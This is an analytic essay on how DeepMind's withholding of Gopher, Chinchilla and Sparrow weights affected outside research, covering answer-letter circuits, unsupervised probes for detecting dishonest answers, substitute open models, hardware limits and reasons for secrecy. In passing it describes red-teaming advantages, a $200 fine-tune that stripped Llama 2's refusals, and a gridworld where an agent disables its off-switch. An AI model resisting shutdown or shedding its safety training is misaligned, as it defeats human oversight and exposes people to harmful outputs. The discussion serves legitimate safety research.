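DeepMind put an interactive plot of one head's queries and keys online. Readers can rotate the tetrahedron, but they can't add points to it to test new cases. For example, Lieberum and colleagues pointed out that their account doesn't settle how the heads would handle a question with the labels 1, 2, C and D.

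DeepMind could have released the recorded activity without releasing the weights. For each correct letter head, the team collected one query, four keys and four values (the information a head copies) on each of 1,024 questions. At 128 numbers each and two bytes per number, that is about 2.4 megabytes per head. With those files, others could have re-analysed the compression to three dimensions and looked for a better description of the clusters, though they couldn't have repeated the patching.

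### Multiple-choice circuits in open models

Lieberum and colleagues left open whether other models work in the same way. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied much the same question in three open-weight models: Olmo with 7 billion weights, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion. They named the Chinchilla study as the closest earlier work and noted that it covered one task and one closed model. They tested their models on MMLU, a set of sentence completions, and a simple exercise in which the question contains the answer and the model only has to find its letter.

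The broad finding also held in Olmo. Only one to four of the 32 heads in each layer noticeably affected the answer letters, and a single head in layer 24 carried most of the information about which letter to choose. But most of Chinchilla's 13 MLPs strongly favoured one or two particular letters, whereas Olmo's raised the scores of all four about equally, so the heads determined the choice.

When the answer labels were random letters (Q, Z, R and X), the open models Olmo and Qwen first favoured A, B, C or D, which weren't in the question, and switched to the right label only in a late layer. Something similar in Chinchilla could explain why the heads specialised in the usual letters only partly accounted for its answers with random ones, but nobody outside DeepMind can check this without the weights.

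Wiegreffe and colleagues didn't repeat the compression to three dimensions, so their study supports the general picture of a few specialised heads but not the specific account of how the correct letter heads work. They did go further than the original study by examining when the model learned to match answers to letters, which Chinchilla's final weights alone would not have allowed. Using snapshots that Olmo's developers had released from different stages of training, they found that this happened between steps 80,000 and 100,000.

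Their choice of models also shows that a task may only briefly require a large model. In DeepMind's tests, only the 70-billion-weight model could do the task, but a year later an open model with 1.5 billion weights could too. Lieberum and colleagues had suspected that the smaller Chinchilla models failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training text, not because the task is inherently hard.

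### Looking for knowledge without labels

DeepMind's researchers included open models in another study of Chinchilla's internal activity, which made the study much easier to check. A language model may repeat a common myth even though its internal activity distinguishes the myth from the truth. If researchers could read that knowledge, they could detect dishonest answers. Labelled examples would help, but people can't reliably label questions that only the model can answer.

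Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way round this, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its internal activity. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity and outputs a probability that the statement is true. The probe never sees the right answers. Training only minimises

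[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term discourages the probe from setting both to one half. The hope was that few things other than knowledge would fit this pattern.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions fits the contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss as well as the correct answers do. The proof can be checked by hand, without a model. For example, a probe could set p(yes) to 1 and p(no) to 0 when a question has an odd number of letters, and do the reverse otherwise. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question, although the probe's output doesn't depend on the answers.

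The proof shows that such useless probes exist, but not that training will find them. So the researchers added distractions to the text. In one test, they put "Banana" or "Shed" at random after film reviews that the probe was supposed to sort into positive and negative. On Chinchilla, accuracy at sorting the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes had learned to detect which of the two words had been added. In another test, the text mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes learned to detect Alice's opinion.

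In a subtler test, the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and gives a wrong answer whenever a text is about a company, but it didn't include her view of the specific text. Almost half of the probes trained on Chinchilla matched her answers.

Farquhar and colleagues ran these tests on Chinchilla and on two models with public weights, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL. They chose T5-11B, which has 11 billion weights, to allow a direct comparison with the original study, which also used it. T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of T5-11B with extra training in following instructions.

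| Distraction | Chinchilla | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Probes often learned the words | Similar on two of three datasets, with lower accuracy | More resistant, but some probes learned the words |
| Alice's stated opinion | Learned after one mention | Learned after one mention | Learned after several repetitions |
| Alice's implied opinion | Almost half of the probes followed her | No clear sign of it | No sign in the accuracy |

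The main criticism therefore doesn't depend on Chinchilla. Anyone can download T5-11B, which takes up about 22 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and run the printed prompts through it. The result on implied opinions rests on Chinchilla alone, but Farquhar and colleagues suspected that repeating the opinion might produce the effect in T5-FLAN-XXL too, which outsiders could test.

The paper acknowledges that outside researchers had already reached parts of the same conclusion. Scott Emmons had worked out from the original study's numbers that a standard statistical method was about 97% to 98% as effective without the special formula. Levinstein and Herrmann had found probes that learned features unrelated to truth.

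### When a smaller or different model is a fair test

How well a public model can substitute for an unreleased one depends on the claim. One suitable model is enough to show that a method can fail, so T5-11B is a fair test of contrast-consistent search. Not finding the problem in T5-11B would be weaker evidence about other models. T5-FLAN-XXL is the same size as T5-11B but was less affected by the distractions, so differences in later training can matter as much as size.

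A substitute model used to test a claim about a mechanism must at least be able to do the task. The 7-billion-weight Chinchilla would have been unsuitable for studying how models match answers to letters, despite coming from the same family, but a much smaller Qwen model was suitable. Models that behave similarly can also have different components, as the MLPs in Olmo and Chinchilla show.

Trends with model size are the hardest findings to transfer from one model family to another. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, larger models in earlier families such as GPT-2 were less accurate. Gopher models became more accurate with size, from 21.7% at 1.4 billion weights to 29.5% at 280 billion, though Rae and colleagues set up the test slightly differently. A researcher using GPT-2 as a stand-in for Gopher would therefore have predicted the wrong direction. Meta's models also improved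 with size.

Recent work on training loss explains some of these problems. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 268 million weights, using many combinations of settings such as the learning rate. Small models were much more sensitive to the settings. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The researchers couldn't recover a reliable scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations per size, but they got an accurate one with 256.

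The researchers concluded that small experiments can reveal how large models behave, but only with far more tuning than is usual. Even then, extrapolation magnifies small errors, so they trust small models less for exact predictions than for questions such as which of two designs is better. They tested this on the placement of one component in the network. Among the small models, one placement's advantage grew with model size, and it was the placement the field had taken years to settle on.

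None of this work measured toxicity or honesty, which may change less regularly with scale. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which as few as 39% of individual tasks improved predictably with scale. They also cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, provided they learned from the same data. If that is right, an outsider choosing a substitute for Gopher should care more about matching its training text than its size. DeepMind's comparison of training texts suggests the same for toxicity, but Gopher's training text, MassiveText, was never public.

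## How much outside research the missing weights delayed

Outsiders could not do research that needed a model about as strong as Gopher or Chinchilla until somebody released an open one. The length of that wait gives a first estimate of how much the missing weights delayed this research.

### When substitutes arrived

| Date | Model | Largest size | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion weights | Paid interface, with a waiting list until November 2021 |
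| December 2021 | Gopher paper | 280 billion | None |
| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI, a volunteer group) | 20 billion | Free download for any use |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla paper | 70 billion | None |
| May 2022 | OPT (Meta) | 175 billion | Download up to 66 billion; the largest on request; non-commercial |
| July 2022 | BLOOM (BigScience, an international research project) | 176 billion | Free download; the licence bans certain harmful uses |
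| September 2022 | Sparrow paper | 70 billion | None |
| February 2023 | LLaMA (Meta) | 65 billion | On application, for research only |
| April 2023 | Pythia (EleutherAI) | 12 billion | Free download for any use, with training snapshots |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta) | 70 billion | Free download; most commercial use allowed |

Two models as big as GPT-3 were available by the summer of 2022, but size was a poor guide to ability. Meta's *LLaMA* paper said that no earlier open model, including OPT, GPT-NeoX and BLOOM, was competitive with Chinchilla. On the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 33.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The largest LLaMA, at 63.4%, was the first open model in the paper's table to pass Gopher.

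Counting from DeepMind's publication dates, outsiders waited about 14 months for an open model comparable to Gopher and 11 months for one comparable to Chinchilla. Gopher dates from December 2020, and counting from then would make the wait 26 months, but outsiders had no published findings to check in the first year.

Sparrow is harder to match with a released model. Llama 2 came with a chat version that Meta had trained on human preferences, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It arrived ten months after Sparrow but, unlike Sparrow, couldn't search the web and had no list of 23 rules to follow. Volunteers had built a simpler model, OpenAssistant, by April 2023. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, lists a version they made by fine-tuning a 30-billion-weight LLaMA on conversations they had written themselves. They made another from Pythia because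 LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use.

Some research could start much sooner. Five months after the Gopher paper, Meta released OPT, a family of models from 125 million weights upwards, on which outsiders could study how toxicity changes with size. Meta's team gave this sort of research as a reason for the release, arguing in *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) that restricted access had held back progress on robustness, bias and toxicity.

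GPT-3's interface was available throughout and was a reasonable substitute for the weights in studies of behaviour. But Zhang and colleagues found it limiting when they compared OPT with GPT-3. On one reading test, they couldn't reproduce GPT-3's published scores through the interface. On a test of recognising hate speech, OPT did much better than GPT-3 (an F1 score of 0.81 against 0.67 in one version). They suspected that OpenAI might have added safety controls to the service that changed GPT-3's answers, but they had no way to check.

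### Did LLaMA match Chinchilla?

The 11-month figure depends on Meta's claim that LLaMA-65B was competitive with Chinchilla. The two models are similar in design, each with 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer, and both were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. LLaMA-65B took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations to train, slightly fewer than Chinchilla.

These are the scores in *LLaMA*, in per cent:

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla | LLaMA-65B |
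|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 79.3 | 83.7 | 85.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.8 | 81.8 | 82.8 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 50.6 | 51.3 | 52.3 |
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 79.2 | 80.8 | 84.2 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.1 | 74.9 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions, after 64 examples | 28.2 | 35.5 | 39.9 |
| TriviaQA, after 64 examples | 57.2 | 64.6 | 73.0 |
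| MMLU, after 5 examples | 60.0 | 67.5 | 63.4 |

LLaMA-65B scored higher than DeepMind's Chinchilla on every reported benchmark except MMLU. Meta's text also lists BoolQ as an exception, but its own table shows LLaMA ahead there. On MMLU, LLaMA trailed by 6.4 points in the social sciences but only 1.8 in the humanities. Meta's researchers thought this might be because they had used just 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while DeepMind had used up to 2 terabytes of books. A brief round of instruction fine-tuning raised LLaMA's MMLU score to 68.9%, but comparing that score with Chinchilla's means comparing a fine-tuned model with an untuned one.

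Meta copied DeepMind's scores from DeepMind's papers, since it couldn't run the models either. Differences in how prompts are worded or how a program marks the answers can shift a score by a point or two, so the narrow leads on PIQA and SIQA mean little. The lead of more than eight points on TriviaQA is harder to attribute to such differences. Meta's claim is fair for general ability, but its model has a real weakness in exam knowledge.

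It's less clear that LLaMA could stand in for Chinchilla in safety research. LLaMA's average toxicity score was 0.128 and Chinchilla's was 0.087, but the two companies ran the test differently, so it's unknown how much of the difference comes from the models.

DeepMind probably shortened the delay it caused by withholding Chinchilla's weights, because its published training findings helped Meta build LLaMA, the model that replaced Chinchilla. Meta's researchers wrote that the Chinchilla scaling laws had inspired their training approach, although they trained their smaller models on far more text than the laws recommend. DeepMind had already reported that a 65-billion-weight model trained on over a trillion tokens would beat much larger ones.

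### Who could have run the models

Most researchers could not have used the weights even if DeepMind had offered them as a free download, because the weights have to fit in the memory of GPUs, the chips that run such models. At two bytes per weight, Gopher takes up 560 gigabytes and Chinchilla 140.

Training takes several times more memory. The Adam method, which DeepMind used, keeps two running averages for every weight, at four bytes each. Adding two bytes for the weight itself makes ten bytes per weight, or 2.8 trillion bytes for Gopher, which matches the 2.5 tebibytes that Rae and colleagues reported. Fine-tuning all of Chinchilla the same way would take about 700 gigabytes.

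In a survey for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), academic AI researchers described the hardware they had in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, usually of one of three types:

| Four of these | Combined memory | Cost of the four | Chinchilla (140 GB) | Gopher (560 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 96 GB | $5,200 | Too big | Too big |
| A6000 | 192 GB | $19,200 | Fits | Too big |
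| A100 | 320 GB | $76,000 | Fits | Too big |

So a fairly well-equipped academic could have run Chinchilla, but none of these setups could have held Gopher or fine-tuned all of Chinchilla's weights. Academics probably had less hardware in 2022 than the table assumes. However, people soon learned to store each weight in one byte with little loss, which would cut Chinchilla to 70 gigabytes. It would then fit on four RTX 3090s, and Gopher would just fit on four A100s. Researchers can also fine-tune a small set of added weights and leave the rest unchanged, which saves most of the memory that training needs.

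Bigger groups had the hardware to run a model like Gopher. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a study led from Stanford University, put 30 language models through the same tests. The researchers ran OPT-175B and BLOOM on eight A100s each. OPT-175B took 3,400 GPU hours, or about 18 days on eight chips. The same tests on GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface would have cost $8,440 if OpenAI hadn't given them credit. They listed Gopher among the models they could not evaluate because they had no access.

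DeepMind's decision clearly blocked the Stanford group from testing Gopher. The tests covered toxicity, bias and disinformation as well as accuracy, and would have made Gopher's results comparable with those of other developers' models. But the group didn't need the weights to run them. Anthropic and Microsoft gave it access to models they had not released, and DeepMind could have done the same.

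Waiting also reduced the hardware needed. LLaMA's 33-billion-weight version did better than Gopher on most of the tests in the table above, though not on MMLU, where it scored 57.8%. It takes up 65 gigabytes and fits on one A100. An academic who got Gopher in December 2021 would have needed more than seven A100s to run it, but 14 months later could have run a roughly comparable model on one.

### Where the time went

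The missing weights delayed outside research by at most the wait for a substitute model, since research can be late for other reasons. New York University's replication of the red-teaming method came out 20 months after DeepMind's paper. It used GPT-2 and BlenderBot, which were both public before DeepMind ran its experiments, so none of those 20 months was spent waiting for a model.

Lieberum and colleagues published their study of Chinchilla's circuits in July 2023, five months after Meta released LLaMA-65B, a model of about the same size, design and ability. An outside group with enough chips could have started looking for the same kinds of attention heads in LLaMA-65B on the day the paper appeared. The closest published follow-up came a year later and used much smaller models.

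| DeepMind's research | What outsiders needed | Wait for a suitable model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated red teaming (February 2022) | Any models that can write and reply | None |
| Toxicity at different sizes (December 2021) | A family of models | About 5 months |
| Work that depends on Chinchilla's general ability (from March 2022) | A model as strong as Chinchilla | About 11 months |
| Training a dialogue agent on human ratings (September 2022) | A strong model to train; the ratings | About 5 months for the model |
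| Circuits for multiple-choice answers (July 2023) | A model that can match answers to letters | None |
| Anything about Gopher, Chinchilla or Sparrow in particular | That model | Still waiting |

The missing weights therefore delayed a limited class of research by close to a year, but delayed most of what outsiders went on to replicate only slightly or not at all. Outsiders have never been able to answer questions about the particular models, though interest in those questions faded as the models went out of date.

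Ben Cottier, who studied how models like GPT-3 spread from one developer to another, estimated in 2022 what different kinds of publication were worth. His figures come with 90% intervals, the ranges he thought 90% likely to contain the true value:

| What a developer publishes | Estimated effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training code | GPT-NeoX-20B two months earlier | 1 to 6 months |
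| GPT-3's training code | OPT-175B two weeks earlier | 1 to 6 weeks |
| A large dataset and the code to process it | GPT-NeoX-20B four weeks earlier | 1 to 10 weeks |
| GPT-3's training settings, such as the learning rate | 8% less computation to replicate it | 1% to 20% |
| The weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM | Performance on practical tasks half a month ahead | 0 to 2 months |

The code was worth more to EleutherAI's volunteers than to Meta, which had more engineers. Cottier estimates that the training settings, which GPT-3's developers did publish, saved about $440,000, with an interval of $68,000 to $1.6 million. EleutherAI copied them because it couldn't afford to search for its own. DeepMind published similar details for Gopher and Chinchilla, so by Cottier's estimates it had already released one of the more useful pieces of information.

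He estimated such a small effect from weights partly because researchers could already do much of their work on model behavior through interfaces. He thought models of GPT-3's type were similar enough that studying BLOOM would rarely reveal much that studying GPT-3 through its interface had not. He accepted that having the weights removes limits on use and allows some kinds of interpretability research, and he expected wide access to OPT-175B and BLOOM to at least double the amount of relevant research. The small effect and the doubling are consistent if most of the additional papers were about understanding models and did little to improve their scores.

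All of this is Cottier's own judgement, informed by a few case studies and conversations with people who had trained such models. He was also estimating progress in capability, and half a month of lost performance on practical tasks can't be converted into an amount of lost safety research. The loss must be larger for interpretability research, because access through an interface doesn't help with it.

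### Evidence from biology

Nobody can observe how much outside research would have happened in 2022 if Gopher's weights had been public. Economists have come closer to measuring this kind of effect in biology, where access to research materials has sometimes changed for reasons unrelated to how promising the materials were.

Heidi Williams (2013) studied how contracts restricting the use of human gene data affected later research and product development. The company Celera sequenced some genes before the public Human Genome Project did, and its contracts limited what others could do with the data. The restrictions lasted until the public project had sequenced the same genes, which took two years at most. Williams compared Celera's genes with those that had been public from the start, and also followed Celera's genes as they became public. She counted papers linking each gene to human traits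 and checked whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test from it. The restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%, and Celera's genes did not fully catch up after the restrictions ended.

Fiona Murray and colleagues (2016) studied how easing restrictions on genetically engineered mice affected later research. The chemical company DuPont held patents on two important kinds and demanded a say in how academics shared and used them. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that removed most of these conditions for academics. Murray and colleagues compared citations to the papers that introduced the affected mice with citations to papers on other engineered mice, before and after the agreements. Research building on the affected mice increased significantly, and much of the increase came from work in new directions.

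Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern (2011) studied biological collections, which store cell lines and microbes, check that they are correctly labeled, and send them to anyone who orders them. Good material is more likely to end up in a collection, so simply comparing deposited material with other material would mislead. Furman and Stern therefore used cases in which whole sets of samples moved to a public collection for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as a university giving up its own store. Citations to papers connected with those samples rose by at least half.

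The effects are large enough to take seriously, but each study differs from DeepMind's case in ways that matter:

- A gene has no substitute. Someone studying a gene linked to a disease can't use a different one, whereas the red-teaming researchers simply used other models.
- Celera let academics look at its data, on conditions. DeepMind gave outsiders no access at all, so the cost for each project that needed Gopher was higher.
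- The collections guaranteed quality and kept samples alive as well as giving access. Some of the rise in citations may be due to that.
- Genes and mice stay useful for decades. Few people wanted to study Gopher by 2024.

The form of the restriction also matters. Bhaven Sampat and Williams (2019) later found that patents on human genes, unlike Celera's contracts, had no measurable effect on follow-on research. Applying the "20% to 30%" figure from the genome to language models would be wrong.

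The mouse study is the most relevant to DeepMind. A timeline of substitutes only measures how long outsiders waited to repeat DeepMind's work. If open access mainly leads people to try new things, withholding the models also prevented studies that nobody thought of because they didn't have the model to work with. That loss can't be counted, but it could well be larger than the delays in the table.

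### Gridworlds, Gemma and Gemma Scope

DeepMind has also publicly released safety tools and models, which gives some idea of what outsiders do when they have access.

In 2017 DeepMind published the code for AI Safety Gridworlds, simple games in which a program moves around a small grid. Each game has a reward that the program sees and, in most cases, a hidden score for what the designers wanted. A program fails if it earns a high reward but a low hidden score. In one game, the program can collect its reward more reliably by pressing a button that disables its off-switch. In another, it can take a short route that pushes a box into a corner, where the box can't be moved back. The games run on an ordinary laptop and involve no language model. In 2020 Alexander Turner and colleagues adapted several of them to test a method that penalises a program for changing what it could achieve later.

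Gemma is a series of open-weight language models that DeepMind's parent company has released since February 2024. The first two had 2 billion and 7 billion weights. Epoch AI lists the 31-billion-weight version of Gemma 4, the latest generation, as released on 2 April 2026. That model takes up 62 gigabytes and fits on a single A100.

Gemma Scope, which followed in July 2024, is a set of tools for looking inside Gemma 2. Tom Lieberum, who led the Chinchilla circuit study, led this project too. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, x, in which many concepts overlap. The autoencoder turns it into a much longer list f, and then tries to rebuild the original:

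f = g(W·x + b)

x̂ = V·f + c

W, V, b and c are learned. In DeepMind's version, g keeps a number if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping most of f at zero, in the hope that each remaining entry stands for one recognisable concept. Training these parameters for every layer of a model takes a lot of compute, and DeepMind did this once so that others didn't have to.

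Outsiders used them quickly. Three examples from the first year are enough to show the range:

- David Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that entries which seem to detect words beginning with a certain letter miss some of those words, because more specific entries take over.
- A Stanford group compared ways of detecting and steering concepts in Gemma 2 in *AxBench* (2025), and found that simpler methods beat the sparse autoencoders.
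- Michael Hanna and colleagues (2025) built an open tool for tracing circuits and made it work with Gemma 2 and components from Gemma Scope.

Two of the three found faults in what DeepMind had released. Outsiders can't do that with the published account of Chinchilla's attention heads.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write in *Gemma Scope 2* that they made a second version because of a surge of work with sparse autoencoders. The new version covers every layer of five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. It adds transcoders, which imitate what a block of the network does to its input and so help researchers follow a computation through several steps. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it also focuses more on chat models. The team mentions there that it has made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority. Other people can now continue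 that research without DeepMind only because the tools were released. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page still presented this version as the current one in July 2026, so Gemma 4 had no equivalent set.

Without DeepMind's weights, at least five outside groups reran or adapted the red-teaming method, at least five worked with the Chinchilla losses after Epoch's researchers read them off the plot, and Anthropic adopted some of Sparrow's rules. These counts are minimums, but citation counts would be no better, because many papers cite a model that their authors never ran.

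Gemma Scope's popularity is a poor measure of what Chinchilla's weights would have achieved. The smallest Gemma 2 runs on a gaming graphics card, whereas Chinchilla needs a server. Gemma Scope also came with tutorials and a website for exploring it without code. Far more people were working on interpretability in 2024 than in 2022, and sparse autoencoders were popular. Several open models of similar quality were available, so some of the Gemma Scope studies would have been done on Llama or Pythia anyway. A fairer guess is that a 2022 release of Chinchilla would have had a few dozen serious users, mostly in groups with their own servers, and that many would have moved to LLaMA the following spring.

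### The gap in late 2026

Open models have since moved much closer to the best publicly available closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

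Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026, after an earlier estimate of three months. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* series estimated the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure is probably the better guide to performance on new tasks.

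Estimates of how far open models lag depend heavily on the method. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, was 71 days behind. A report that year by Cottier and others at Epoch AI, which Time covered, put the gap at about a year and noted that the same model had taken 16 months to match the first GPT-4. The 71-day and 16-month figures can both be right because Epoch counted from the original GPT-4, while Raschka counted from the first closed model with the same score as Llama, which was later and better than the original GPT-4.

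These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 11 months between Chinchilla and LLaMA. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, so his chart would have left out Gopher and Chinchilla. He points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. DeepMind had Gopher for a year before publishing anything about it, and outsiders in 2026 have no better way of knowing what a laboratory is studying on an unannounced model.

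Getting the weights sooner doesn't help researchers who can't run the model. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the model has 3 trillion weights, more than ten times as many as Gopher. At two bytes each, they take up 6 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 75 A100s. Storing each weight in half a byte would reduce that to 19. The typical academic in the 2024 survey, with four GPUs, would have to rent computing power, access the model through someone else's interface, or study a smaller model such as Gemma 4.

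## Reasons for withholding the models, and access short of release

DeepMind never published a full explanation of why it withheld the weights. The evidence for its reasons comes from a few passages in its papers, some interviews and one answer to a direct question. The reasons differ for Gopher and Sparrow.

### What DeepMind said

Gopher's model card rules out public release but gives no reason. Elsewhere in the card, DeepMind warns that the training text contains toxic passages and probably personal information. It is especially concerned that the model could be used to spread false information or to generate racist or sexist text to harm people.

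Rae and colleagues listed "controlled or staged release strategies" among the ways to reduce harm after pretraining. They argued that safety depends on the application, since a chatbot should avoid toxic language but a translation program may have to preserve it. That is a good reason to control who uses a model and for what, but it doesn't explain why DeepMind planned no release at all.

In 2022, an outside researcher asked why DeepMind had not released Gopher's training code, data and weights. Geoffrey Irving gave the most direct explanation, saying that the aim was to reduce the "diffusion of objects that can cause harm if not aligned further". Aligning a model means training it to do what people intend.

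The public announcement of Gopher, *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), was vaguer. It promised that DeepMind would be cautious and would be open about its models' limitations. It offered outsiders no way to use Gopher. On the same day, DeepMind published a catalogue of 21 risks from language models, with malicious use as one of its six categories.

Irving told VentureBeat that DeepMind had not deployed Sparrow because of "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". DeepMind's own tests support this, since training had failed to help with five of the rules and had raised the measured bias. Irving also said that Sparrow would need to work across languages and cultures, and that DeepMind's researchers shouldn't be the only people deciding its rules. These are sound reasons not to offer Sparrow to the public, but weaker reasons to withhold it from researchers who wanted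 to study the flaws.

### What others inferred

DeepMind may have withheld the models to protect commercial secrets, though in 2022 it was still publishing results that its competitors could use. Its later conduct fits this explanation, but that was after OpenAI's ChatGPT had turned chatbots into a business. In 2025 Slashdot carried a report that DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One researcher there couldn't imagine the company publishing something like Google's 2017 transformer paper, the basis of modern language models, for general use today.

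Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, signalled the change in Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023). He complained of "freeloaders", including nation states, who read other people's research without contributing any. His complaint combines a commercial worry with a security worry, and he may not have separated the two.

DeepMind could also have had a commercial motive for release. The Algorithmic Bridge's *DeepMind's Sparrow vs OpenAI's ChatGPT* pointed out that DeepMind had announced Sparrow first, and that the popularity and investment OpenAI gained from ChatGPT could have gone to DeepMind. A company can, as OpenAI did, sell access to a chatbot without giving away its weights.

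DeepMind may also have withheld the models for fear of embarrassment. In February 2023 its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in one day after people noticed a factual error in an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard. Copyright could explain why DeepMind kept the training text private, since 27% of Gopher's training data came from books, some published as recently as 2008. No one from DeepMind has confirmed either motive.

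The testimony about Google's other teams is better, but they were separate from DeepMind until the two merged in April 2023. Iulia Turc, a former engineer at Google Research, said that ethical concerns were the most important reason for not releasing models such as LaMDA. She added that this can sound like public relations, but that her managers were genuinely worried. Google Research did release T5 and the very large Switch Transformer, but it withheld LaMDA and PaLM. Turc's account makes it more believable that people at DeepMind felt the same way, though she wasn't describing their decision.

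### The case for letting insiders go first

Perez and colleagues gave the best argument for keeping a model inside the laboratory, at least for a time. They began with the advantages attackers have. An attacker needs only one fault, so the developer's testers have to find every one. Attackers may also think of harms that nobody tested for, and an attack that works on one model often works on another.

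The testers have advantages of their own:

- They can send as many queries as their computers allow, whereas companies usually limit outsiders.
- They can read the training text and look inside the model. They can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output and so help in designing attacks.
- They know details that the company keeps private, such as which kinds of contact information the training text contains. Perez and colleagues warned that this protection may be limited, because attackers can practise on a similar model.
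- They can start before anyone else and repair the faults they find.

A developer that publishes the weights loses most of this control. Attackers can run the model without limits and calculate its gradients, and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Safety training then offers little protection. Simon Lermen and colleagues (2023) used one GPU and less than $200 to fine-tune the 70-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 to comply with harmful requests. The fine-tuned model refused only about 1% of such requests on two tests.

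Gopher had faults of this sort. It had memorised some real mobile numbers, and DeepMind could not have removed them from other people's copies. I think it was reasonable not to publish the full-size model's weights in December 2021, when these faults were known and unrepaired.

The argument for withholding is much weaker for the small models in the Gopher family. OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, had been public since 2019, and EleutherAI's GPT-J, with 6 billion, since June 2021. Releasing the Gopher model with 417 million weights would have given attackers almost nothing new, but it would have helped outsiders study how toxicity changes with size.

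A head start also has to end eventually. Hassabis later suggested that laboratories might openly release only models about a year behind the best ones. Under that rule, Chinchilla's weights would have been due for release in spring 2023.

### Independent checkers

Limiting access to insiders gives them an advantage, but it also prevents outsiders from checking their work. Outsiders could not even send questions to Gopher, as an attacker can with a commercial chatbot, so nobody outside DeepMind could find out whether its testers had missed a type of harm.

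DeepMind's staff also have a stake in what its safety tests find. The company deserves credit for publishing many embarrassing examples, but readers can't tell what it left out. Attackers may also think of harms that its testers didn't expect, so it helps to have more testers with different backgrounds, including some from outside the company.

Perez and colleagues partly accepted this, noting that a company can lift its query limits for outside red teams that want to help. Their argument for giving testers more access than attackers also applies to testers outside the company.

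### Would releasing the weights have speeded up rivals?

Another possible reason for secrecy is that open research speeds up AI progress, leaving less time to make it safe. Hassabis told Time that DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing the Chinchilla research would be unethical, since less scrupulous firms could use it to build stronger models and release them without safeguards. DeepMind published it anyway, partly because "we weren't the only people to know".

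The paper was very useful to a competitor. Hoffmann and colleagues listed how much computation and text they recommended for nine model sizes, the largest with 10 trillion weights, and called their methods "easy to reproduce". They also gave Chinchilla's settings and the changes they had made since Gopher, such as a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training).

The scaling formula gives a rough estimate of how much computation the advice saves. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, a model of Gopher's size would need about 540 billion tokens to reach Chinchilla's loss. Training it would take about one and a half times as much computation as training Chinchilla did, and the larger model would also take more computation to run.

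If DeepMind's main fear had been speeding up its rivals, it would have made more sense to withhold Chinchilla's training recipe than its weights. The big laboratories already had the chips and engineers to train their own models, and the recipe helped them use both better. The weights would have helped them less, and would have mattered more to people who couldn't spend the millions of dollars that training such a model cost.

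The choice makes more sense if DeepMind was mainly worried about misuse by people with little money, which also fits Irving's remark about diffusion. But that protection ended when someone posted the weights of LLaMA, Meta's rival to Chinchilla, on the forum 4chan for anyone to download, about a week after Meta sent them to approved researchers.

DeepMind may have slowed its rivals more by waiting to publish than by withholding the models. By one outside estimate, the Gopher paper could have been ready nine months sooner. There is no sign of a similar delay for Chinchilla, though its paper was probably more useful to competitors.

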